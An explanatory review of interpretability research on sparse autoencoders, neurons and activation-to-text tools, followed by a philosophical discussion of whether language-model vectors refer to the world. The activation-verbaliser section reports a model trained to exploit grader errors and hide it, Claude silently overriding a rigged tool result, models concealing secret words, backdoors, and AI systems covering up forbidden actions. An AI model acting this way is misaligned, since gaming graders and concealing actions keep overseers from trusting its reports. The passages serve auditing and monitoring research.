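Researchers tested whether a smaller autoencoder's set of latents was complete by adding latents from a larger one. If an added latent duplicates information the smaller autoencoder already has, the reconstruction gets worse because that information is counted twice. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller autoencoder was missing something. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match in the smaller autoencoder.

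Larger dictionaries also split latents. In earlier work, a latent for base64, a code that writes binary data as text, became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. Leask and colleagues found that latents can merge too. For example, a small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

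The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions at right angles and both are present with strength 1. Using both latents gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" latent that points halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the combined latent has the lower loss, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

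To test whether latents were atomic, the researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the latent for the Android operating system included Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

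These results show that dictionary size affects which concepts researchers find, but they are weaker evidence that "Einstein" isn't a unit for the model. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes Einstein. People can also break "bachelor" down into "unmarried" and "man" and still use it as one concept. The study covered only two fairly small models, and its authors were unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

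A sparse autoencoder's latents therefore reflect both structure in the model's vectors and choices made in designing the autoencoder. A latent for "make sure" responds to something that occurs in the vectors, but the sparsity penalty and dictionary size partly determine whether blue squares get their own latent. The comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries described earlier are another reason not to assume that a latent with a sensible name is a concept the model uses.

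### Circles and surfaces

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 latents, which Joshua Engels and others found in 2024, that together arrange the days of the week in a circle. Seven days around a circle are 51.4° apart, so a network could find the day three days after Saturday by turning 154.3° to reach Tuesday. The circle needs two directions because it lies in a plane, and neither direction alone represents a day of the week. Seven separate latents could represent all the days without representing that Sunday is next to Monday.

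Locations require at least two coordinates, so a network that represents them linearly will lay cities out on a surface. The number helix is more complicated. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found geometric structure behind a counting task. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape in more dimensions.

Such shapes give another reason latents split as dictionaries grow. If a network stores the length of a line of text as a position on a curve, an autoencoder can cover the curve with ten latents or fifty. The curve has no natural divisions, so neither number is more correct than the other.

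The evidence is still consistent with a weaker linear hypothesis, in which a feature may occupy a few directions instead of one. But finding a circular representation doesn't show that the network calculates by moving around the circle. Llama, for example, uses base-10 addition even for the months of the year, as mentioned earlier.

### Going back to neurons

Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, now thinks that the case for superposition rested on mistakes. In an informal essay, he argues that ordinary architecture problems made the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, hard to interpret. When he retrained the model with later improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT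 Technology Review, the original cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

He makes a similar claim about language models. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counted the two poles of each neuron's activity separately, he estimates that about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent oddities were offshoots of a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

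Other researchers have followed this up. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the essay, presents neurons as sparse and predictable units that people can describe concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods.

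Neurons have one clear advantage over latents. The network applies a non-linear step to each neuron separately, so neurons are units of its computation whether or not anyone trains a second network to find them. But how finely neurons divide concepts depends on the size of the network, just as how finely latents divide them depends on the autoencoder's dictionary size. Cammarata reports that in a smaller network one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in a larger network separate neurons cover particular kinds.

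*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Labelling neurons doesn't explain what thousands of them do together, just as someone could look up nearly every word of a book in a foreign language and still not follow the argument. Cammarata treats his percentages as a rough guide, since they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response to include.

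### The same picture from different parts

A network may be badly organised inside even if we can inspect every neuron. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Researchers can also display each inner neuron's activity at every position as a picture, and see exactly how the image comes together.

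One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred variations from them. Over many generations, the program changed the networks' connections and added neurons, and one line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained another network conventionally to draw exactly the same skull.

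The two networks' outputs matched, but their internal representations looked very different. The evolved network came close to what the researchers call a unified factored representation, in which one mechanism handles each regularity and separate regularities don't interfere. The trained network had a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that several disconnected mechanisms do what one could have done, as if a model had one way of adding numbers for physics and another for calculus. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, changing someone's hair colour might also change the leaves behind them.

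Kumar and colleagues found that altering a single weight was far more likely to change the picture in a meaningful way in the better organised networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match in everything we observe and still respond differently to intervention. The hypothesis is that large models have the same disorder, which would make it harder for them to generalise to unfamiliar material, create new things and keep learning.

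These results from networks that draw a skull may not carry over to language models. The conventional network was trained to match one fixed image, so training didn't reward it for using the same mechanism twice. A language model has to handle millions of sentences with a limited number of connections, so reuse would help it much more. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better in general.

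The number experiments offer some mixed evidence about a larger model. Gemma's shared arrangement of numbers across text and images looks unified, but its use of different directions for each looks like a mild fracture. Better results on new problems wouldn't refute the hypothesis, which holds that performance can improve while the organisation stays poor. But they would weaken the prediction that the disorder does serious harm, and models have improved a great deal on such problems since 2025.

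### Defining a concept and using it

A similar mismatch can appear in a model's behaviour alone. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

They start by asking why exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions, called a keystone set, can therefore rule out all the human mistakes:

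if a person's f agrees with f* on the keystone set, then f = f*

Correct answers to the keystone questions may not show that a language model understands a concept, because the model may make mistakes no person would make. If a model answers these questions correctly but still interprets the concept wrongly, Mancoridis and colleagues call its understanding a potemkin, after the fake villages of legend.

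The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models did so correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, generate new ones and edit existing ones. The table shows the potemkin rate, which is based on errors in these tasks on concepts the model had defined correctly.

| Task | Average | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
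|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The first row looks worse than it is because the researchers doubled the error rate. Guessing gets half the classification questions wrong, so doubling makes a score of 1 equal to chance. A rate of 0.55 means the models got about 27% of the questions wrong.

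People who can define a concept also probably can't always use it. Students recite definitions they can't apply, and a critic who knows what a sonnet is may write a bad one. Producing a rhyme takes skill as well as knowledge of the scheme, and that skill is harder for a system that receives text as tokens instead of sounds. Classification is a fairer test, but whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias is partly a matter of opinion, even when experts supply the labels. The inconsistency is the hardest result to explain away, as when GPT-4o rejected its own rhyme. A second, automated test also found high rates of potemkins, although it could give only a lower bound.

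All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. There is newer evidence on rhyme, at least. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, can complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with "rabbit". Researchers used a tool that turns activation vectors into English and found signs of the planned rhyme in the model's vectors from before it wrote the second line.

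### Turning activations into text

*LatentQA*, an early version of such a tool, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This training required examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for such examples by using two models that check each other.

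The first, the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a prompt in which an activation vector takes the place of one word's embedding, and it writes a few short paragraphs about the vector. The second, the reconstructor, is another copy that stops at the layer the vector came from. It sees only the text and has to produce the vector. Training reduces the average error,

loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

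where h is the original vector, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English in place of the list of latents.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. They measured success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Training on the summaries alone gave 0.3–0.4, and further training raised this to 0.6–0.8.

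In the rhyme experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the text for the end of the first line, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting vectors to Claude's activation. Claude then stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled.

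A second experiment is more convincing because the edit didn't mention the answer. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number in a prompt that hinted even numbers earned a reward, and Claude answered 42. The verbaliser's text mentioned the reward, though Claude's answer didn't. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and steered Claude with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

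Other methods can also be used to check the verbaliser's text. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis with sparse features supported this, as a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the problem and outweighed the tool's result.

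The natural language autoencoder also helped audit a model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that graded it and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with this tool could find the root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared models trained to conceal a secret word with their original versions and recovered the word in most cases from the differences between their vectors.

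### When a false description passes the test

Anthropic counts an explanation of a vector as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a text can identify a vector without describing it correctly. For example, a verbaliser might write "fourteen" for every vector about thirteen, "fifteen" for every vector about fourteen, and so on. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to subtract one, so every reconstruction could be perfect even though every description was false.

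Training on ordinary summaries makes a private code unlikely, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to normal English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, which would be surprising if the information were hidden in such a code. But a paraphrase would keep a detail such as "fourteen" even if it were false, so this test can't detect false statements that the reconstructor has learned to use. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases where the reconstruction depends on the wording of a claim even though the claim is false.

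False statements are common. Given a text about Korean history, the verbaliser might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, so they expected further training to reduce false claims, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

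That paper also identifies a kind of useful information that the score doesn't reward. Suppose one entry of a vector is equally likely to be 5 or −5 in some passages, and 1 or −1 in others. A text that specifies the kind of passage gives the reader useful information. But the reconstructor's best prediction is 0 in both cases, so its average error doesn't change and the verbaliser gets no reward for including the information.

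Another worry is that the texts mostly summarise what the model has read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Anurin, who found that they did in the publicly released versions. One model's reconstructor could even use texts from another model's verbaliser, though this lost roughly 20–60% of what the main stage of training had gained. The planned rhyme is evidence that the texts can do more than summarise, because "rabbit" did not appear in the first line. Still, a convincing text about a vector may add little to what someone could learn from reading the prompt.

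Simpler tools leave less room for made-up explanations. The Jacobian lens, for example, uses a linear map, which can't write a plausible story but also can't express a complicated thought. The lens reads out the concepts represented at a middle layer by using Jacobians, tables that show how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. It averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one linear map for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding groups that gave poor readings, which made it more reliable at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

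### Is full explanation still the goal?

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translation tools as the basis for monitoring its models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

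Lindsey also gives reasons about the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and they can get a possible answer much faster from a paragraph of English than from an analysis of thousands of features.

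*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. The team had already published negative results on using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks and made work on them a lower priority.

Cammarata concludes the opposite, that researchers gave up on fully explaining neural networks because they wrongly believed the networks were tangled. If most neurons are understandable, AI agents could study them one by one and test explanations on a huge scale. His evidence makes this worth trying, but nobody has yet shown that it can explain a whole language model.

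The argument for mechanisms doesn't depend on his being right about neurons, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbaliser is itself a black box. It can't show which part of a vector led to a statement, and it might add inferences that the vector doesn't contain. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) may not be able to name the trigger, even though mechanistic methods can detect it. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for every vector, which makes it too slow to use on every word of a long transcript.

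The change of priorities makes sense for catching misbehaviour in current models, because an investigator can use a rough description as a lead and check it by other means, as with the rigged calculation. A rough description is less help in working out how a network represents something. A verbaliser may correctly describe a vector as being about the number thirteen, but researchers still have to take the vector apart to find out whether the network stores thirteen as a point on a helix, a pair of digits or an entry in a memorised table.

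## Whether a model's internal vectors refer to the world

If researchers knew exactly how a network stores thirteen, they could probably tell that the vector stands for thirteen, because the relations between numbers determine which number is which. But even if a set of vectors matched all the relations between cities, it would still be unclear what makes one of them stand for Paris.

The sentence "Paris has twenty districts" is true of the French capital but not of Paris, Texas. When a chatbot trained only on text produces the sentence, readers assume it is about the French capital. Either something in the chatbot is also about that city, or the connection to the city comes entirely from the readers.

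### Why a map isn't enough

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reviews several studies that found something like a map in language models. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues used probes on several language models to predict the coordinates of cities and countries and whether two countries share a border. The probes did better than chance on every model and best on the larger ones. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick drew small grids out of text characters and showed GPT-3 a few examples of positions labelled "north", "left" and so on. GPT-3 could then label directions that weren't in the examples, even after the researchers had rotated the whole grid.

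The rotated grids also show that the relations between a map's directions can't determine which way is north, because turning the map leaves those relations unchanged. GPT-3 needed the examples to work that out. Similarly, an internal map of French cities would fit France, a scale model of France, or an imaginary country with the same layout. Resemblance also isn't enough for representation, since Paris resembles a map of Paris as much as the map resembles Paris, but the city doesn't represent the map.

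### Five notions of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors of a system trained on text can be about anything besides text, even if no one interprets them. They call this the vector grounding problem because it applies Harnad's symbol grounding problem to networks that compute with vectors. They found that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different things.

| Notion | What it connects | Example |
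|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it stands for | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and the system's sensory or motor representations | "Paris" and a mental picture of a street there |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Paris", "capital" and "France" |
| Communicative | The ways two speakers understand a conversation | A travel agent asks a caller which Paris they mean |
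| Epistemic | An expression and stored information | "Paris" and its entry in a database of cities |

In "The Vector Grounding Problem", Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. Relational grounding only links words to other words, like the Chinese dictionary in Harnad's example. A database entry is another representation, so it needs grounding too. A caller and a travel agent can settle which Paris they mean only if their words can already refer to a city. A mental picture of a street also needs something that makes it a picture of that street.

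Coelho Mollo and Millière separate sensorimotor from referential grounding by imagining a model that learns from recordings of people's sensory and motor signals, much as a language model learns from their text. Its words would be richly linked to sights and movements. But it would have learned only from people's contact with the world rather than its own, so whether its words refer to the world would still be an open question.

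This is a good argument against the idea that links between words and pictures are enough. It is less effective against Harnad's current position, which requires a system to act on the things its words stand for.

### Selection for carrying information

Their own answer comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by what it is for. In their version, a state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

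1. The state carries information about the thing, through some chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

Even tree rings meet the first condition. The second gives the state a function, in the sense that the heart has the function of pumping blood. Hearts exist today because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood. Similarly, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it has failed at its function, so it misrepresents what is there. History therefore provides the standard of correctness that the causal structure of an adding circuit doesn't provide.

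A text-only model meets the first condition indirectly. What people write about Paris depends partly on Paris, and what the model learns depends on what they write. This chain is long, but so are many of the chains that connect people's thoughts to things in the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are still about uranium.

The second condition is harder, because a language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on the text. So the two philosophers look for another task that training might select for.

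They find the clearest case in preference tuning. After a model has learned to predict text, developers collect people's judgements of its answers and adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. The raters' instructions usually include factual accuracy. If raters reward "Paris has twenty districts" and penalise "Paris has thirty districts", training will tend to keep the internal states that lead to the right answer, which is right because of how the French have divided their capital. The model doesn't have to be reliable for its states to be about the world. When it invents a fact, it misrepresents the world, which it could do only if its states were about the world.

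They are more tentative about text prediction alone. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network with a limited number of connections may do better by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. The best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned only to predict moves in written records of Othello games. Researchers found directions in its activations that marked each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

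Othello has fixed rules, and the moves so far determine the whole board. Ordinary text is much less constrained, so Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that prediction may produce reference in limited domains.

Their third candidate is learning from examples in a prompt. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with their codes, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and it produced good codes for other colours. The network's connections don't change as it does this, but some research suggests that processing the examples works like a brief round of training. Any reference a state gained this way would last only as long as the prompt.

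### The city or the raters' opinions

Tying reference to a network's history has the odd consequence that two identical networks can differ in whether their states refer to anything. Suppose an untrained network starts with random connections that, by coincidence, exactly match those of a trained chatbot. It would produce "Paris has twenty districts" just as reliably as the chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this network Swamp LLM and conclude that its states would refer to nothing, because no training had selected them.

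Every probe and intervention would give the same results on the two networks. So if this account is right, researchers can't tell what a vector refers to by examining the network alone; they also need to know how it was trained. The training history gives them a reason to call some of the chatbot's answers mistakes, but it adds no detail about how the chatbot produces its answers.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what training selected for. A state that tracks how many districts Paris has will normally also track how many the raters think it has. If a misprint in a popular guidebook led the raters to believe there were twenty-one, training would reward "twenty-one". This suggests that the state's function is to track the raters' opinions at least as much as the actual number of districts.

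Biological cases raise a similar problem. A frog snaps at flies but also at small pellets, so its visual states might represent flies or just small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about finding one exact answer. But the choice matters more for a chatbot, whose internal vectors might represent a city or just what some people believe about it. Some kinds of training partly avoid the problem. If a program checks the model's sums, for example, the reward for its answer to 13 + 6 doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

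In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider the possibility that models have contents that don't match human concepts. A vector that researchers label "Paris" might track a mixture of the city, its government and its fashion industry that helps predict text but has no name in any language.

### Why they think images and bodies are optional

If preference tuning is enough for reference, a model doesn't need images to refer to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that training on images isn't enough. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures with captions. They consider it a poor candidate for reference because it succeeds by matching patterns of pixels with patterns of words, and nothing in its training gives its states the function of tracking the world.

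This fits badly with what they say about Othello-GPT. If tracking the board helps Othello-GPT predict moves, then tracking whether the Eiffel Tower is in a picture should help CLIP choose the right caption. The case for CLIP is weaker because captions are less strict than the rules of Othello, but it is the same kind of case.

Their argument about robots is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into simple actions, and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody trains the language model on whether the actions succeed, so the robot's body can't change what the language model's states were selected for.

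Newer robotic systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, learn from images, language, the robot's own posture and records of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that training keeps some of these systems' internal states because those states help the robot bring about the intended result. For example, if a robot has to load thirteen crates and miscounts them, the load will be wrong regardless of what anyone thinks about it.

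How much this adds depends on the training. A robot that only learns to copy recorded movements resembles the imaginary model that learns from recordings of people's senses. A robot that tries to load crates, fails and adjusts has a standard of success that doesn't come from a recording.

### The octopus

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

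In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the objects the messages are about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. On their view, its answers have no meaning except what the castaways read into them. The chatbot's sentence about Paris would likewise have only the meaning its readers give it, since the chatbot doesn't intend to tell anyone anything.

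They also expected the octopus to give itself away when one castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and so discuss a version in which nobody ever catches the octopus. This version keeps the argument about meaning but drops the prediction about performance.

The argument about meaning depends heavily on how the term is defined. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, a system without intentions can't produce it, whatever its internal states. A neuron that detects edges doesn't intend to communicate either, but it may represent an edge.

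The octopus story also leaves out correction. An octopus that only listens is like a model that has only learned to predict text. Suppose the octopus instead tells a castaway that there are coconuts on the north beach, gets an angry reply, and changes how it answers questions about coconuts. Its internal states would start to depend on where the coconuts are, in roughly the way the selection account requires.

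### Harnad's demand for action

Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* applies his original argument to language models. He distinguishes a verbal Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, from a robotic one, which also requires it to be indistinguishable in what it can do with the things it talks about. He thinks grounding requires the abilities the robotic test measures, and that cameras alone don't provide them.

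In direct grounding, a learner discovers by trial and error which features distinguish one kind of thing from another, using feedback from doing the right or wrong thing with each kind. In indirect grounding, the learner learns a new category from a description whose words are already grounded, as in his earlier zebra example. Studies of dictionaries suggest that about 1,000 directly grounded words could be enough to define all the others.

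A person who has never been to Paris can therefore ground the name in words such as "city" and "river". According to Harnad, a text-only model can't do this because it has no directly grounded words to start from. He calls its fluent answers "cheating" because it exploits a vast store of text by people whose words are grounded. Yet he accepts that a reader whose own words are grounded can learn a new one from a chatbot's definition, just as they could from a dictionary.

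This position is fairly testable for robots. But Harnad needs a reason why feedback from handling objects can ground a word while feedback about the truth of a sentence can't. One possible reason is that a robot that drops a crate gets direct feedback, while a false sentence about Paris is corrected only if a person notices. The learner does get its information differently in the two cases, but the dispute is about whether that changes what its words refer to.

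### Cojocariu's objection

Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that of the five notions only referential grounding is relevant, but argues that stating conditions for it just produces another description in language. In his view, grounding starts with an organism's encounters with its surroundings. A cat tracking a mouse is connected to the mouse without words. A child who learns the word "cat" attaches the word to a connection she has already formed by meeting cats.

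He grants that training selects a model's internal states, but says that it selects them for producing acceptable language rather than for tracking the world. Theories of selection became convincing through cases such as the frog, where the world itself does the selecting, because a frog that fails to track flies goes hungry. A language model instead learns from text and takes its standard of truth from raters who are in contact with the world. The raters' judgements are grounded, but the model only gets a reward for certain sentences.

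The causal chains differ too. If someone removes the fly, the frog's detector stops firing, but a model's states stay the same when the world changes and the text doesn't. Cojocariu summarises the difference as "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". In his example, settlers take a chatbot to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a deadly vacuum, but the chatbot still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

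The Mars example shows that a model can be out of date, which isn't the same as failing to refer. If Paris merged two of its districts tomorrow, a sailor who hadn't heard the news would still say that it has twenty districts. He would be wrong about Paris, which is possible only if his words refer to Paris. People also refer to Napoleon, although nobody alive has ever been able to track him. Cojocariu can answer that the sailor has other encounters with the world to build on, but that would mean referring to Paris doesn't require a current link to it.

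Another of his examples is a photograph of a cat, which records the scene accurately and has a strong causal link to it. He thinks nobody would say that the photograph refers to the cat. He may be right, but if the cat has an identical twin, most people would say that the photograph shows the one that was in front of the camera. So causal history settles which cat the picture is of, and this is part of what a theory of reference has to explain.

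His strongest point is that if a system has learned all the traces that human experience leaves in language, no conversation with it can show whether it has had any such experience. This equally undermines attempts to prove and to disprove grounding by quizzing a chatbot.

### Reference through a community's use

Perhaps reference doesn't depend on the vectors. Kripke held that names refer through a chain of use. Someone gives a person or place a name, others pick it up, and each new speaker who intends to use it as others do refers to the same thing. Many people have heard only one thing about the mathematician Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. Dedekind found them first, yet these people are still talking about Peano, and what they say about him is false.

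Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. They argue, as Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, that the words in a model's training text have histories of being used to refer, so they are more than bare shapes. Koch (2025) argues similarly that a model can inherit the reference of names from its training data. On this view, "Paris" in the chatbot's sentence refers to Paris, even if the chatbot's internal map is poor or missing, because the chatbot got the word from people who used it for Paris.

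This account of words is attractive, but it doesn't settle whether vectors refer to anything. A sentence the model produces could refer to Paris even if no single internal state did, just as a printed timetable can list trains to Paris without the printer representing the city.

It also has trouble with names shared by several things. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that when an expression can stand for different things, only the speaker's intention settles which one it stands for, and that language models have no such intentions. Both cities called Paris have a history of use, so history alone doesn't determine which one the chatbot's sentence is about. If a user has just asked about France, the user's intention may settle it, but if the chatbot brings up Paris unprompted, there is no user's intention to rely on.

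Rhee suggests that a model acquires from text an internal, numerical version of the abilities by which people recognise what a speaker is referring to. A speaker who refers to Paris, for example, can also tell it from its namesake in Texas, accept corrections, and continue the conversation sensibly. The context would then activate the relevant part of what the model has acquired. Researchers could check this by replacing the vector for "Paris" with one from a passage about Texas and seeing whether the chatbot then mentions Dallas instead of the Seine. If it did, the vector would at least help determine which city the conversation was about. Rhee still considers any such reference derivative, because its source is human practice.

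### One sentence from four systems

The table shows whether, on each of these views, "Paris" refers to the city when each of four systems produces "Paris has twenty districts." The robot starts as the tuned chatbot and then learns to deliver parcels in Paris.

| View | Model that has only learned to predict text | Chatbot tuned for accuracy | Chance duplicate of the chatbot | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
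| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Perhaps, in limited domains | Yes | No | Yes |
| Communal use | Yes | Yes | Only if it takes the name from a user | Yes |
| Bender and Koller | No | No | No | Only if it intends to communicate |
| Harnad | No | No | No | Only if it has learned enough categories by acting |
| Cojocariu | No | No | No | Not if it learns from batches of recorded data |

The chance duplicate has the same internal map as the chatbot, but under all of these views the map is not enough to make the duplicate's word refer to Paris. The views differ on what else is needed: a history of selection, a history of use, an intention, or the system's own interactions with things.

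### Human and model ratings of concepts

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compares human and model concepts using ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings come from two existing collections. The Glasgow Norms, from 829 people, cover features such as how emotional or familiar a word is. The Lancaster Norms, from 3,500 people, cover how strongly someone experiences a concept through each sense and through actions with different parts of the body.

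The models' ratings agreed most with human ratings on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and only minimally on motor features. Models also trained on images came closer to human ratings on features related to vision. Because the improvement was in the features that images should affect, it is probably not just due to those models being more capable in general.

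In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see such models as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses. The results are good evidence that text leaves out part of what people know about things they can see or handle, but they provide little evidence about reference. Someone blind from birth may rate the visual features of "ruby" differently from a sighted person, yet both use the word to refer to rubies. The results are therefore fully compatible with the selection and communal accounts.

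Harnad would expect the gap, but better scores wouldn't satisfy him, because a rating is still a verbal answer. He would be right not to rely on scores, because models can improve them by learning more about what people report, without touching or moving anything. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites later work by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved models' ratings.

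The 2023 article *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if text-only and grounded systems have measurably different representations, they can't be equally good models of the human mind, and human data should show which is better. If their representations don't differ, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for explaining human behaviour. These comparisons test how well a model resembles people, but a system could refer to Paris while resembling people very little.

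The Othello experiment is more directly relevant to the selection account. It shows that an internal state can carry information about a board and affect the network's predictions. Because the network learned only from game records, researchers also know what training rewarded. The experiment isn't evidence against Bender and Koller's view, because the network has no intention to communicate, or against Harnad's, because the network has never physically moved a piece.

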